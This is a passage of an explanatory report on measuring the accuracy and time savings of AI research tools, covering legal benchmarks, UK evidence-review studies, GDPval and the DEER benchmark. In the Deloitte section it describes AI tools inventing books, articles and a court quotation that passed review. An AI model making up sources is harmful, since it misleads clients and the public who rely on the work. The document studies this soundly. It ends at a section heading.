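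Even so, the graders compared each answer with a stated standard, which a preference test doesn't do. In a study described in Stanford Report's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, 16 law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers to 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors either kind of answer contained.

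### Errors in the official answer

Grading legal research against a model answer can fail because the answer may become outdated before testing. One Vals question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The model answer was three as of March 2025, including Colorado, whose law was due to lapse on 1 July. By the time Vals collected the responses, the correct answer was two, which ChatGPT gave.

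A reference can also be incomplete from the start. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months each year compiling a 200-page comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned this compilation into a set of test questions called LaborBench. Afane and colleagues, a Stanford team that includes Hariri and Ho, then tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. The tools were STARA, which some members of the team had helped develop, and the 50-state survey features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, two widely used commercial products. All three produce surveys of statutes, not deep research reports.

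| Tool | Accuracy (%) | Share of listed provisions found (%) | "Yes" where the compilation had "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83 | 87 | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 29 | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 91 | 596 |

The last column overstates the number of false claims STARA made about the law. When the team read the statutes behind STARA's 181 apparent errors, it found that 135 of the answers were right and the department's lawyers had missed the provision. For example, one question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. STARA answered "yes" for West Virginia and lost a point because the compilation listed no such power there, but section 21A-6-17 of the West Virginia Code grants it. After the team corrected these entries, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%.

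The omissions matter to people who claim benefits. The largest group of omissions concerned the grounds on which a state can let someone keep overpaid benefits. For California, the compilation listed only financial hardship, but the statute also covers cases where repayment would be unfair or where the employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, the department missed nine provisions across 31 questions. States word the same rule in different ways and sometimes place it in a definition or a cross-reference, so a lawyer working through 50 codes can easily overlook it.

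Some disagreements are harder to settle. The team counted Minnesota as having a self-employment programme because it runs one that works in an equivalent way, but another lawyer might not count it. In two of the 46 remaining errors, STARA cited a law from the wrong state. The other 44 were errors of reasoning. In Michigan, for instance, STARA mistook a power to share information about food stamps for a power to deduct them. But many of the 44 involved expired rules that are still printed in the code, and the questions didn't specify whether those should count.

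The compilation also included rules that exist only in regulations or official policy, while STARA searched only statutes. STARA therefore missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that allow people to look only for part-time work. Scoring these omissions as errors is fair if the user wants to know the rule, but they don't show that STARA misread a statute.

Like DeepFact-Eval's corrected scores, STARA's 92% still includes some mistakes scored as correct, those it shares with the compilation, because the team reviewed only the answers where the two disagreed. The team didn't fully review the commercial products. On three sample questions, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false claims were right, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. If Westlaw's rate held for all 596 of its apparent false claims, about 63 would be right and its accuracy would rise to about 62%. STARA would still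 be well ahead, but the published comparison of 92% with 58% exaggerates the gap.

The commercial products also worked under different conditions. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of the background that the other tools received. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

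An auditor who checks an AI report against an official reference should therefore read the statute before marking an entry as false because the reference doesn't include it. This is practical when the tool gives an exact citation, as STARA did. It doesn't help with provisions that neither the tool nor the reference lists, because the auditor has no citation to follow and would have to search the state's code.

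## Time saved and time spent checking in UK government evidence reviews

Reading the statute behind every disputed answer takes hours, and those hours count against whatever the tool saved. The account looks like this:

net saving = hours without AI − (hours to produce the AI draft + verification + revision)

Verification is the time people spend checking a report before they can rely on it, and revision is the time they spend improving it. The UK government study *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) recorded most of these times for two researchers who reviewed the same topic, one with AI tools and one without.

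### One brief, two researchers

Egan and colleagues work at the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the UK Cabinet Office. They ran the comparison from January to March 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). DCMS's research programme supported it. Deep research agents weren't on sale yet, so they tested an AI-assisted review rather than an agent's report. The researcher with AI used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the writing.

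The topic was how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both researchers were junior staff who had been at BIT for about two years and had written evidence reviews before. They worked apart, with the same brief, search terms, criteria for including studies and templates. Each recorded the hours spent on each phase:

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
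|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 14 |
| Revision | 18.25 | 27 | −8.75 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | 27.25 |

The five phases add up to the totals, so the totals include revision. (The news site PublicTechnology gave the AI-assisted revision as 27.5 hours, but the phases would then add up to 91 hours.) Before revision, the researcher with AI had spent 36 fewer hours than the other researcher. Revision reduced the difference to 27.25 hours, or 23% of the other researcher's total time.

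Some of the time saved in scanning was spent later on choosing papers. The researcher without AI opened and skimmed many papers while scanning, and could then choose among them quickly. The researcher with AI relied on the tools' summaries, finished scanning sooner and took longer to choose. Across the whole project, the tools saved 40 hours in three phases and added 12.75 hours in the other two.

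The saving might be slightly larger next time, because the scanning hours include four that the researcher spent trying out tools. Without them, the saving would be 31.25 hours, or about 27%. But with only one person on each side, the study can't separate the effect of the tools from differences between the researchers. Two researchers using the same method might easily differ by a quarter in the time they take.

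### How the departments judged the first drafts

The departments thought the draft written without AI was stronger. Reviewers found the AI-assisted draft wordier, stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It tended to present each study's findings in isolation, while the other draft explained how the findings fitted together. Egan and colleagues give this as one reason the AI-assisted draft took longer to revise.

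The reviewers also knew which draft was AI-assisted. Several said that reading a review felt different when they knew its author could explain every decision, and the AI-assisted draft made them more suspicious. They may therefore have asked for more changes to it than they would have in a blind test. But the repetition and the missing links between studies sound like real faults that someone had to fix.

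The totals cover only the two researchers' hours. Senior staff at BIT and officials in the departments also read both drafts, but nobody reported how long that took. If their suspicion made them read the AI-assisted draft more slowly, the true saving was smaller than 27.25 hours.

### How much checking would use up the saving

Egan and colleagues didn't record verification time separately. The researcher compared Claude's screening decisions with the papers and probed its summaries, so the selection and analysis hours already include some checking. The researcher caught at least one important mistake, where Claude's output wrongly described a study as not covering the UK, although a footnote in the paper said it did. Claude also made subtle errors when it drafted from many summaries at once.

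Nobody audited the finished reviews for errors, though, and a department might want a fuller check before it relied on one. The table adds such a check to the AI-assisted total:

| Additional verification (hours) | Total with AI (hours) | Net saving (hours) | Share of 117.75 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 | 27.25 | 23% |
| 10 | 100.5 | 17.25 | 15% |
| 20 | 110.5 | 7.25 | 6% |
| 27.25 | 117.75 | 0 | 0% |
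| 40 | 130.5 | −12.75 | −11% |

The AI-assisted review saved 27.25 hours and drew on 22 studies, so about 74 minutes of extra checking per study would cancel the saving. So would checking 96 extra claims at the DeepFact experts' unaided pace of roughly 17 minutes per claim. Only extra checking counts, because a careful department would check the other review too. If that review needed 10 hours of checking, the AI-assisted one could take 37.25 hours to check before the saving was gone.

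If an agent writes its draft in half an hour and revision again takes 27 hours, verification could take up to 90.25 hours before the saving disappeared. The person checking the report hasn't read any of the studies, though. Reading and summarising about 20 papers took the researcher without AI 34 hours, and if the checker needs as long, the saving falls to 56.25 hours. Looking for omissions means repeating the search and selection as well, which would take another 33 hours. That would leave a saving of 23.25 hours, less than the AI-assisted researcher saved in 2024, because the checker would have redone everything except the writing.

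These hours come from one topic and two people. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that checking time depends on how novel the material is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what happens if the report is wrong, so it can't be inferred from the length of an output. A specialist who already knows the 20 papers might need a few hours, while a policy official new to the field might need more than the 34 hours.

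If reviewers skip the check, any remaining errors still take time to correct later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes calculating a break-even correction time per error by dividing the time saved per task by the number of additional errors per task that reach the reader. If the AI-assisted review contained one more error than the other review, the tools saved time overall only if that error took less than 27.25 hours to correct. An error found after publication can cost far more, as in the Deloitte report to the Australian government.

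### Two credible reviews with different evidence

The two reviews cited 38 different studies between them. Sixteen appeared only in the review written without AI, 18 only in the AI-assisted one and four in both. BIT judged both lists credible because they contained relevant papers from reputable sources. Unlike Bencze and colleagues in their dental study, BIT had no list of eligible papers, so it could not count how many each review had missed.

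The topic was broad, the scanning phase lasted only two weeks, and two people had to judge which studies mattered most, so the small overlap isn't evidence that the AI tools missed 16 essential papers. The search tools also differed, and the first pages of Google Scholar and Elicit results for the same query had no papers in common. A second researcher working without AI might have produced a list different from both.

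Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the other review, which is an advantage in a review of the UK economy. But eight of the AI-assisted review's 22 studies dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one of the other's 20. Older studies were less useful because the departments were interested in technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

Each review also named six ways in which new technology affects growth, and BIT counted four of them as similar, which is generous. Under "cost barriers", one review said that large firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs, particularly for small firms. These claims could lead to opposite policies. Under "human capital", one review said that firms with more expertise gain more from technology, while the other reversed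 cause and effect and said that adopting technology increases knowledge.

Each review also reached three conclusions, and two of the three covered the same themes in both reviews. The AI-assisted review's third conclusion was that manufacturers should embrace robotics, which is advice to firms and gives a government department little to act on.

An official who received only one of the reviews would have had no sign that another search could lead to different evidence.

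### Ten researchers try AI tools for the Foreign Office

A larger UK pilot asked researchers what they thought of AI tools in their ordinary work. It took place at Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that writes evidence reviews on request for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which paid for the pilot. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results. Ten researchers used the tools on 19 outputs between October 2024 and April 2025.

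Fifteen of the outputs were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of desk research. The others were a one-day evidence summary, an annotated bibliography and two longer reports on emerging issues. The team tested a general chat tool built on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for managing systematic reviews. The team didn't name the products.

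After each output, the researcher filled in a form that asked about five qualities of the tool. The team then coded each comment as positive, mixed or negative. The researchers also took the same poll at the start, middle and end of the pilot, and scored their agreement with statements about the tools from 1 to 5. The published percentages convert into these counts:

| Quality | Positive | Mixed | Negative | First poll | Last poll |
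|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of output | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Validity | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Relevance | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Verifiability | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Speed | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

(The percentages fit 18 comments per quality, although the paper lists 19.)

Speed got the best scores in the polls and only one negative comment. Output quality, which covered accuracy and completeness, got more negative than positive comments. The research assistant did better than the chat tool on verifiability, meaning how easily a researcher could trace and confirm the sources. It received three positive comments and one negative, while the chat tool received two positive and three negative.

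Researchers also judged how useful and usable the tools had been for each output. They rated the tools "ideal" for four outputs, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and no use for three. Avis and colleagues conclude that the tools helped people get to know a topic but were ill-suited to complex questions with several parts. K4DD's questions are often of this kind, and many concern subjects with little existing research.

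The pilot's own rules may have contributed to this result. To avoid legal problems, K4DD banned researchers from uploading documents, yet one researcher noted that the assistant's output improved when it had access to full papers. The team also told researchers not to use AI to generate text for the reviews, so the pilot tested AI's help with research more than its drafting.

The pilot recorded perceptions but didn't count errors in the outputs or time the work with and without the tools, so its results can't provide a value for any term in the net-saving account. The speed ratings are particularly weak evidence. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and their estimates of the speed-up were wrong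 by about 40 percentage points. Evidence reviews differ from software development, but researchers who watch a summary appear in seconds could make the same mistake.

*Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a prototype with the same problem. The software searches databases of academic papers, suggests themes and returns a table of the most relevant studies. A test user praised it for providing "a solid evidence base within minutes", but the department reported no checking time. In the BIT comparison, the researcher working without AI spent 23 of 117.75 hours on scanning, so a tool that eliminated scanning would save at most 20% of the total time.

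Neither the BIT study nor the K4DD pilot tested a current deep research agent. The BIT team came closest in a side test, giving ChatGPT 4 a 350-word brief and asking it to go straight to conclusions. Staff found the answer sensible but too general to act on. Newer tools may do better, at least at finding papers. Avis and colleagues note that Haman and Školník advised researchers against using ChatGPT after testing it in 2023, but recommended deep research after repeating the test with it in 2025.

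### Timed reviews in other professions

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI measured how long professionals take to assess an AI system's work across 44 occupations. The tasks came from people with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. The outputs included documents, slides and spreadsheets rather than deep research reports. On 220 tasks, experts said they took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves. Software recorded an average of 109 minutes for reviewing a model's version.

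The team then worked out what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task unaided

The win rate is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to a professional's. For GPT-5 it was 39%, and the model needed about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the saving is 44 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. The same sum for the other models gives:

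| Model | Win rate | Expected redoing (minutes) | Net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 354 | −60 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 286 | 6 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 262 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 246 | 44 |

If each review takes 109 minutes, a model needs a win rate of about 28% before it starts to save any time. At GPT-5's win rate, there is no time saving once a review takes 153 minutes.

Some of these assumptions are unfavourable to the models. Professionals seldom start again from scratch, and experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore recalculates the result with repair times ranging from zero to that of a full redo, and gets a speed-up of between 1.12 and 3.56 times. The upper limit doesn't depend on the quality of the draft, because the professional would spend 109 minutes checking even a perfect one.

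The 109 minutes are only a rough measure of verification time. The graders compared the model's work with a person's, which may take longer than reading one draft. But they only had to decide which was better, whereas someone who signs a report may need to trace every figure. The 404 minutes are also uncertain, because the experts estimated them. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks. Using that average would raise GPT-5's speed-up to about 1.24.

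Patwardhan and colleagues work at OpenAI, which makes these models. Their calculation is still much less favorable to GPT-5 than the naive comparison of 404 minutes with 4.5 minutes, which makes the model look 90 times faster.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to a deep research report. In November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists used a Google DeepMind prototype to assess the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The prototype, running Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted an outline and then each section from about 1,660 papers. The scientists checked, rewrote and extended the drafts through 104 versions. The final report had about 7,900 words.

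The system logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work by the scientists, and participants estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, a net saving of roughly 53 to 153 hours. Only the logged time was measured, and it is approximate because it leaves out work done outside the system. The 13 scientists co-authored the paper with the Google staff, who were testing their own prototype.

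The logged time is also short for a full check, at about 35 minutes for each of the 79 papers the report cited at its peak, including all writing and discussion. The scientists either already knew much of the literature, read papers outside the system, or didn't check every source in full. The paper gives no error count for the final report, so we can't tell whether the check was sufficient.

The hours varied greatly by section. The introduction took half an hour and grew from 501 to 526 words. The section on whether the currents have already slowed, where the evidence conflicts, took nearly 15 hours. It grew from 675 to 2,376 words, and its references from seven to 31. The scientists contributed 58.3% of the final report's content, which means they spent much of this time adding what the draft lacked.

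Neither study measured the errors that remained after the check. An older experiment with management consultants, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, recorded both time and mistakes on a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. According to Lijo, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The second group saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and it would probably take a consultant's client longer than that.

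### Deciding how much to check

A better agent should need less checking, but perhaps not as much less as its accuracy suggests. Lijo's paper includes a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose a draft has a probability q of containing one serious error, and a checker who looks for it takes κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The checking time that minimises the total is

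V = κ × ln(q / q*), where q* = κ / (c − R)

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below the threshold q*. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q* is about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 18 minutes. If the error rate falls tenfold, to 3%, the best checking time falls by only two thirds, to about 6 minutes.

In this model the improvement doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because the checker checks less. About 0.85% of finished drafts contain an error in both cases. A checker who believes the error rate is 3% when it is really 30% stops after 6 minutes and lets through ten times as many drafts with errors.

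The model assumes at most one serious error per draft, which fits a one-page brief much better than a report with hundreds of claims. Lijo tested part of it on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures from company accounts. When Lijo gave it the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The instructions specified the penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the test doesn't show how people would behave.

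Someone who wants to check less needs to know how often the tool fails on that kind of work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer in this position. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Without measured failure rates, the lawyer must check everything or accept the risk. Measuring those rates also takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% requires 352 fully checked drafts with no errors. An update to the model could make that result out of date.

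## The Deloitte report to the Australian government

In August 2025 a legal researcher found false references in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte's staff had used AI for particular tasks, so the report was not the unedited output of a deep research agent. It is better evidence of how people check AI-assisted work than of how accurate agents are.

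### What the department paid for

The department runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes a largely automated IT system that suspends payments and records demerit points. People who keep missing obligations can lose a week's payment, then two weeks', then the payment altogether. About 641,000 people a month had such obligations in late 2024.

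In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000), to check whether this system worked as the law and government policy required. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a final report of more than 200 pages dated 4 July. Most press accounts say the department published them in July, but its secretary gave the date as 14 August, according to the news site Region (2025). The department received a journalist's first questions about false references on 22 August.

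### Which AI tools Deloitte used and when it disclosed them

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. It had used generative AI for three jobs:

- **Analysing the IT system's code.** The employment department had agreed to this and hosted the tool itself.
- **Shortening a summary of a court case.** Staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, which runs GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.
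- **Completing and formatting citations.** Staff gave the same two tools a source list and draft citations, and asked for them in a set style.

Deloitte said its AI tools had introduced errors into the citations. This is plausible, because a language model asked to complete a citation can make up a missing title or page range.

The employment department hadn't heard this explanation. In its first letter to the department, on 22 August, Deloitte admitted errors in the footnotes but did not mention AI. In a later letter, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had given Finance a different account and asked the firm to correct the record.

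The public did not learn of any AI use until 3 October, when the department posted a revised report whose methodology section disclosed a tool chain using GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This tool was used for code analysis, and Deloitte's list of changes doesn't mention disclosing the tools used on the citations. Some readers connected the tool to the false references, and Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, blamed the code analysis for them. This conflicts with Deloitte's letter to Finance, but the letter is the firm's own account, and Deloitte had an interest in keeping the errors separate from its main analysis.

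### How a reader noticed

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report. The first he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (The Independent, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*).

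Rudge became suspicious because he knew who had written what. A reader from another field would have seen a real professor, a real publisher and a believable title. Confirming the suspicion took much less expertise, since anyone could search a library catalogue or ask Crawford, who said the book didn't exist.

The department had looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Nine were about broken web links and three were about page numbers. The citations to Crawford's supposed books had no links, so a check for broken links couldn't catch them. Automated citation scores that skip statements without a web address have the same weakness.

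Deloitte's own checks also failed, and its accounts of them differ. On 2 September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some but not all of the errors. In an apology dated 14 October, its chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

### Works that don't exist and an invented quotation

When the department first asked about four academic sources, Deloitte replied the same day with what it called corrected references:

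| Cited in the report | What was wrong | Deloitte's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | No such book | A chapter she co-wrote in another 2021 book |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | No such book | A 2020 collection she co-edited |
| Carolyn Adams, a 2012 article on social security | No such article | Her 2014 article on the Information Commissioner's office, plus a 2008 article by other authors |
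| Terry Carney, a 2024 article on automating compliance | Wrong title | His article in the same journal issue |

Deloitte told the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". This description fits the Carney entry but not the Adams entry, whose replacement has a different subject, journal and year. Deloitte seems to have looked for a real work to replace an invented one.

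The court case was *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading challenge to "robodebt", an automated scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. The report quoted "Justice Davis" as saying that a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge, whose name is spelled Davies, had issued consent orders, which record terms that both sides accept. The orders contained neither the quotation nor any paragraphs 25 and 26. The report also gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

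Rudge considered this worse than the invented books because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance. Department staff found another legal error that is at least as relevant. Both documents cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act as the law behind the scheme, and staff noted that these sections don't exist. The corrected Statement of Assurance cites sections 41AC to 42Z.

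Staff found this when they checked the footnotes one by one after the press enquiries. They marked about a third of the final report's 140 or so entries for review. Many of the problems were minor, such as a missing co-author, but for about 20 entries (including repeats) they couldn't find the document. Their check also had errors, such as flagging a wrong report number for an Ombudsman's investigation in three footnotes but not in two others.

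The check also recorded only whether the sources existed and matched their citations, not whether they supported the text. For example, Deloitte cited Carney's article for a recommendation to build the IT system from flexible modules, but the journalist said in his enquiry that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modules would allow more individual treatment. This might make the recommendation compatible with Carney's argument, but it doesn't show that his article supports it.

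### The correction and the refund

Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the *Amato* quotation, which was in the main text. The revised report deleted the quotation, rewrote the case summary and, according to Jacobs, cut the reference list from 141 works to 127. This correction was also incomplete, since the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists another corrected version dated 3 February 2026.

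Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract. The department had asked for the repayment because the report fell below professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Greens senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund. In December officials said they might seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's code for suppliers, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

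Checking the references beforehand would have cost much less than the refund. At the DeepFact experts' unaided pace of roughly 17 minutes per claim, checking 140 entries would take about 40 hours. The refund comes to more than A$2,400 for each of those hours, not counting staff time spent on corrections.

### Whether the conclusions survived

The department said the review kept its substance and no recommendation had changed. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings. Rudge disagreed. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), he said that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology".

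A false reference weakens a conclusion only as far as the conclusion depends on it. The review's main findings included poor documentation and undetected system defects. Deloitte said it had drawn on the system's code, department records and staff interviews, and deleting Crawford's supposed books does not affect that evidence. Separate evidence also supported the broader conclusion that the scheme had serious problems. Austaxpolicy noted that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had found earlier that August that agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under the scheme.

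The academic references seem to have contributed little to the findings. In the original Statement of Assurance, a footnote cited two works as examples of the academic literature the team had reviewed, and one was a nonexistent book attributed to Crawford. The corrected footnote cites nine works, but not the chapter that Deloitte had offered as the right reference five weeks earlier. The sentence that the footnote supports didn't change. This supports Deloitte's claim that the findings stand, but also Rudge's complaint that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without anyone having read it.

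Rudge objected to the methodology because, he said, AI had done a core task, the code analysis. The department had approved the tool, but its use was not disclosed to the public. The released letters mention no errors in the code analysis and no outside check of it. After the complaints, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, and the changes it listed were to citations, the *Amato* summary, wording and the AI disclosure.

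Outside readers also can't see much of the other evidence, including the interview records, so they have to trust that Deloitte checked its work. The false references are a good reason to trust it less, but they don't refute the technical findings, because a firm that was careless with footnotes may still have been careful with its code. Even so, a department about to spend money on a technical recommendation would have good reason to check the analysis behind it first, and anyone using the legal passages should read the statutes and orders.

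### Why incidents give no error rate

Other reports have since turned out to contain similar errors, but the published accounts don't credit a subject specialist with finding them. In 2026 EY withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes after GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined it. GPTZero judged more than 70% of the report's 27 citations to be invented or wrong, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*.

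A Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia contained errors that anyone could find by adding up the figures. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes one scenario with costs of A$396 million and A$116 million. These add up to A$512 million, but Deloitte's report gave the total as A$823 million. The state government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the modelling or conclusions. That is harder to accept here than in the federal case, because a wrong total is more likely than a wrong footnote to affect the conclusions of a cost study.

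Such cases prove that invented sources can get past the checks of a large firm and its client, and the released letters show where those checks failed. They can't show how often it happens. The number of known incidents depends on three things:

known incidents = reports written with AI × share with serious errors × chance that someone finds and publicises them

The number of scandals isn't enough to estimate how many reports are faulty, because readers may miss some. If consultancies wrote 1,000 such reports and two became scandals, the error rate would be 0.2% if readers caught every faulty report, but 20% if they caught only one in a hundred. The chance of discovery also varies between reports. The Deloitte report was public, named its sources and reached someone who knew a supposed author's work, while a confidential report might never reach such a reader.

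The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about concerns with the firm's work. It also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors weren't "undetected elsewhere". But agencies can only report errors they have noticed. To estimate an error rate, specialists would have to check every report in a random sample, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

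## Expert-written guidance for automated judges

Specialists can estimate an error rate by checking a random sample of reports, but they have to repeat the work for each new agent. Several benchmarks therefore have experts write down in advance what a good report must contain, and an automated judge applies their notes to any number of reports. The main example is *DEER*, which LG AI Research published with university co-authors in December 2025 and revised for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

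### From exam questions to report tasks

The team counted the topics in several thousand queries to its own deep research system. Most users weren't specialists, and many queries were fragments of longer conversations, so the team copied only the mix of topics. For the content, it drew 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard, expert-written questions with short answers. The questions came from 13 subjects, including physics, economics and linguistics.

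Experts with at least a master's degree or equivalent experience then rewrote each question as a request for a report. They read the question, its answer and the explanation to work out which concepts the question tested. They removed anything that gave the answer away and added directions on scope. A second expert from the same field reviewed each task.

One task is about value iteration, a method for finding the best long-run decisions when the results of each action are uncertain. It starts with a guess at how valuable each situation is and improves the guess in rounds. The report must explain when the guesses converge "geometrically", meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round.

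The team left out questions that were too difficult for a language model to evaluate. This makes the benchmark more practical, but it also removes the topics where an automated judge would probably disagree most with experts.

### What the guidance tells the judge

For each task, the same experts wrote guidance that lists what the report has to cover. The value iteration guidance has 12 points. One is a proof that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Another is this bound:

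largest error after k rounds ≤ γ^k / (1 − γ) × largest change in the first round

If γ is 0.9 and the first round changes no value by more than 1, the error after 50 rounds is at most about 0.05. According to the guidance, convergence doesn't depend on whether rewards are positive or negative, and a report should include a case where convergence fails, such as γ = 1. Without these notes, a judge might accept a fluent report with the false claim that convergence requires positive rewards.

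The judge's instructions give the guidance "absolute priority". On a rubric item about coverage, a report can score at most 6 out of 10 if it lacks one core element and at most 4 if it lacks several.

A mistake in the guidance can therefore lower a sound report's score. One of the 12 points requires a proof that unbounded rewards can violate the shrinking condition. But in the standard proof the rewards cancel out when two guesses are compared, so they can't affect the factor γ. Unbounded rewards may instead leave the values with no upper limit. Such rewards also can't arise in the setting the guidance prescribes, with finitely many situations and actions, if each action has a fixed reward. A careful report would explain this and might lose marks for it, even though a second expert reviewed the guidance.

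Another point requires examples to state how the author controlled the random numbers in them. The team told its experts to list only mandatory content, but a good theoretical report could reasonably leave out this detail.

### Seven dimensions and a fixed rubric

The guidance differs by task, but the rubric stays the same so that developers can compare an agent's weaknesses across subjects. To write it, a panel of experts drew on 80 professional standards from 20 fields, such as reporting rules for clinical trials and the American Historical Association's standards of conduct. Ten other experts then voted on whether each criterion was necessary and clear.

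The rubric covers seven dimensions. The judge reads the whole report to score request fulfilment, analytical soundness, structural coherence, format and style, and ethics. Scores for the other two, information integrity and information sufficiency, come from a separate check of the report's claims.

The revised version has 101 rubric items, down from 130 in the first. Of the 101, 66 measure whether the report covers something and 35 measure how well it does so. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10. Within each criterion, the software averages the coverage items and the quality items separately, then averages the two results. For example, a report with coverage scores of 4 and 6 and a quality score of 9 on one criterion gets (5 + 9) / 2 = 7. A report can therefore make up for much of what it omits by treating the rest well.

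### Which claims the separate check covers

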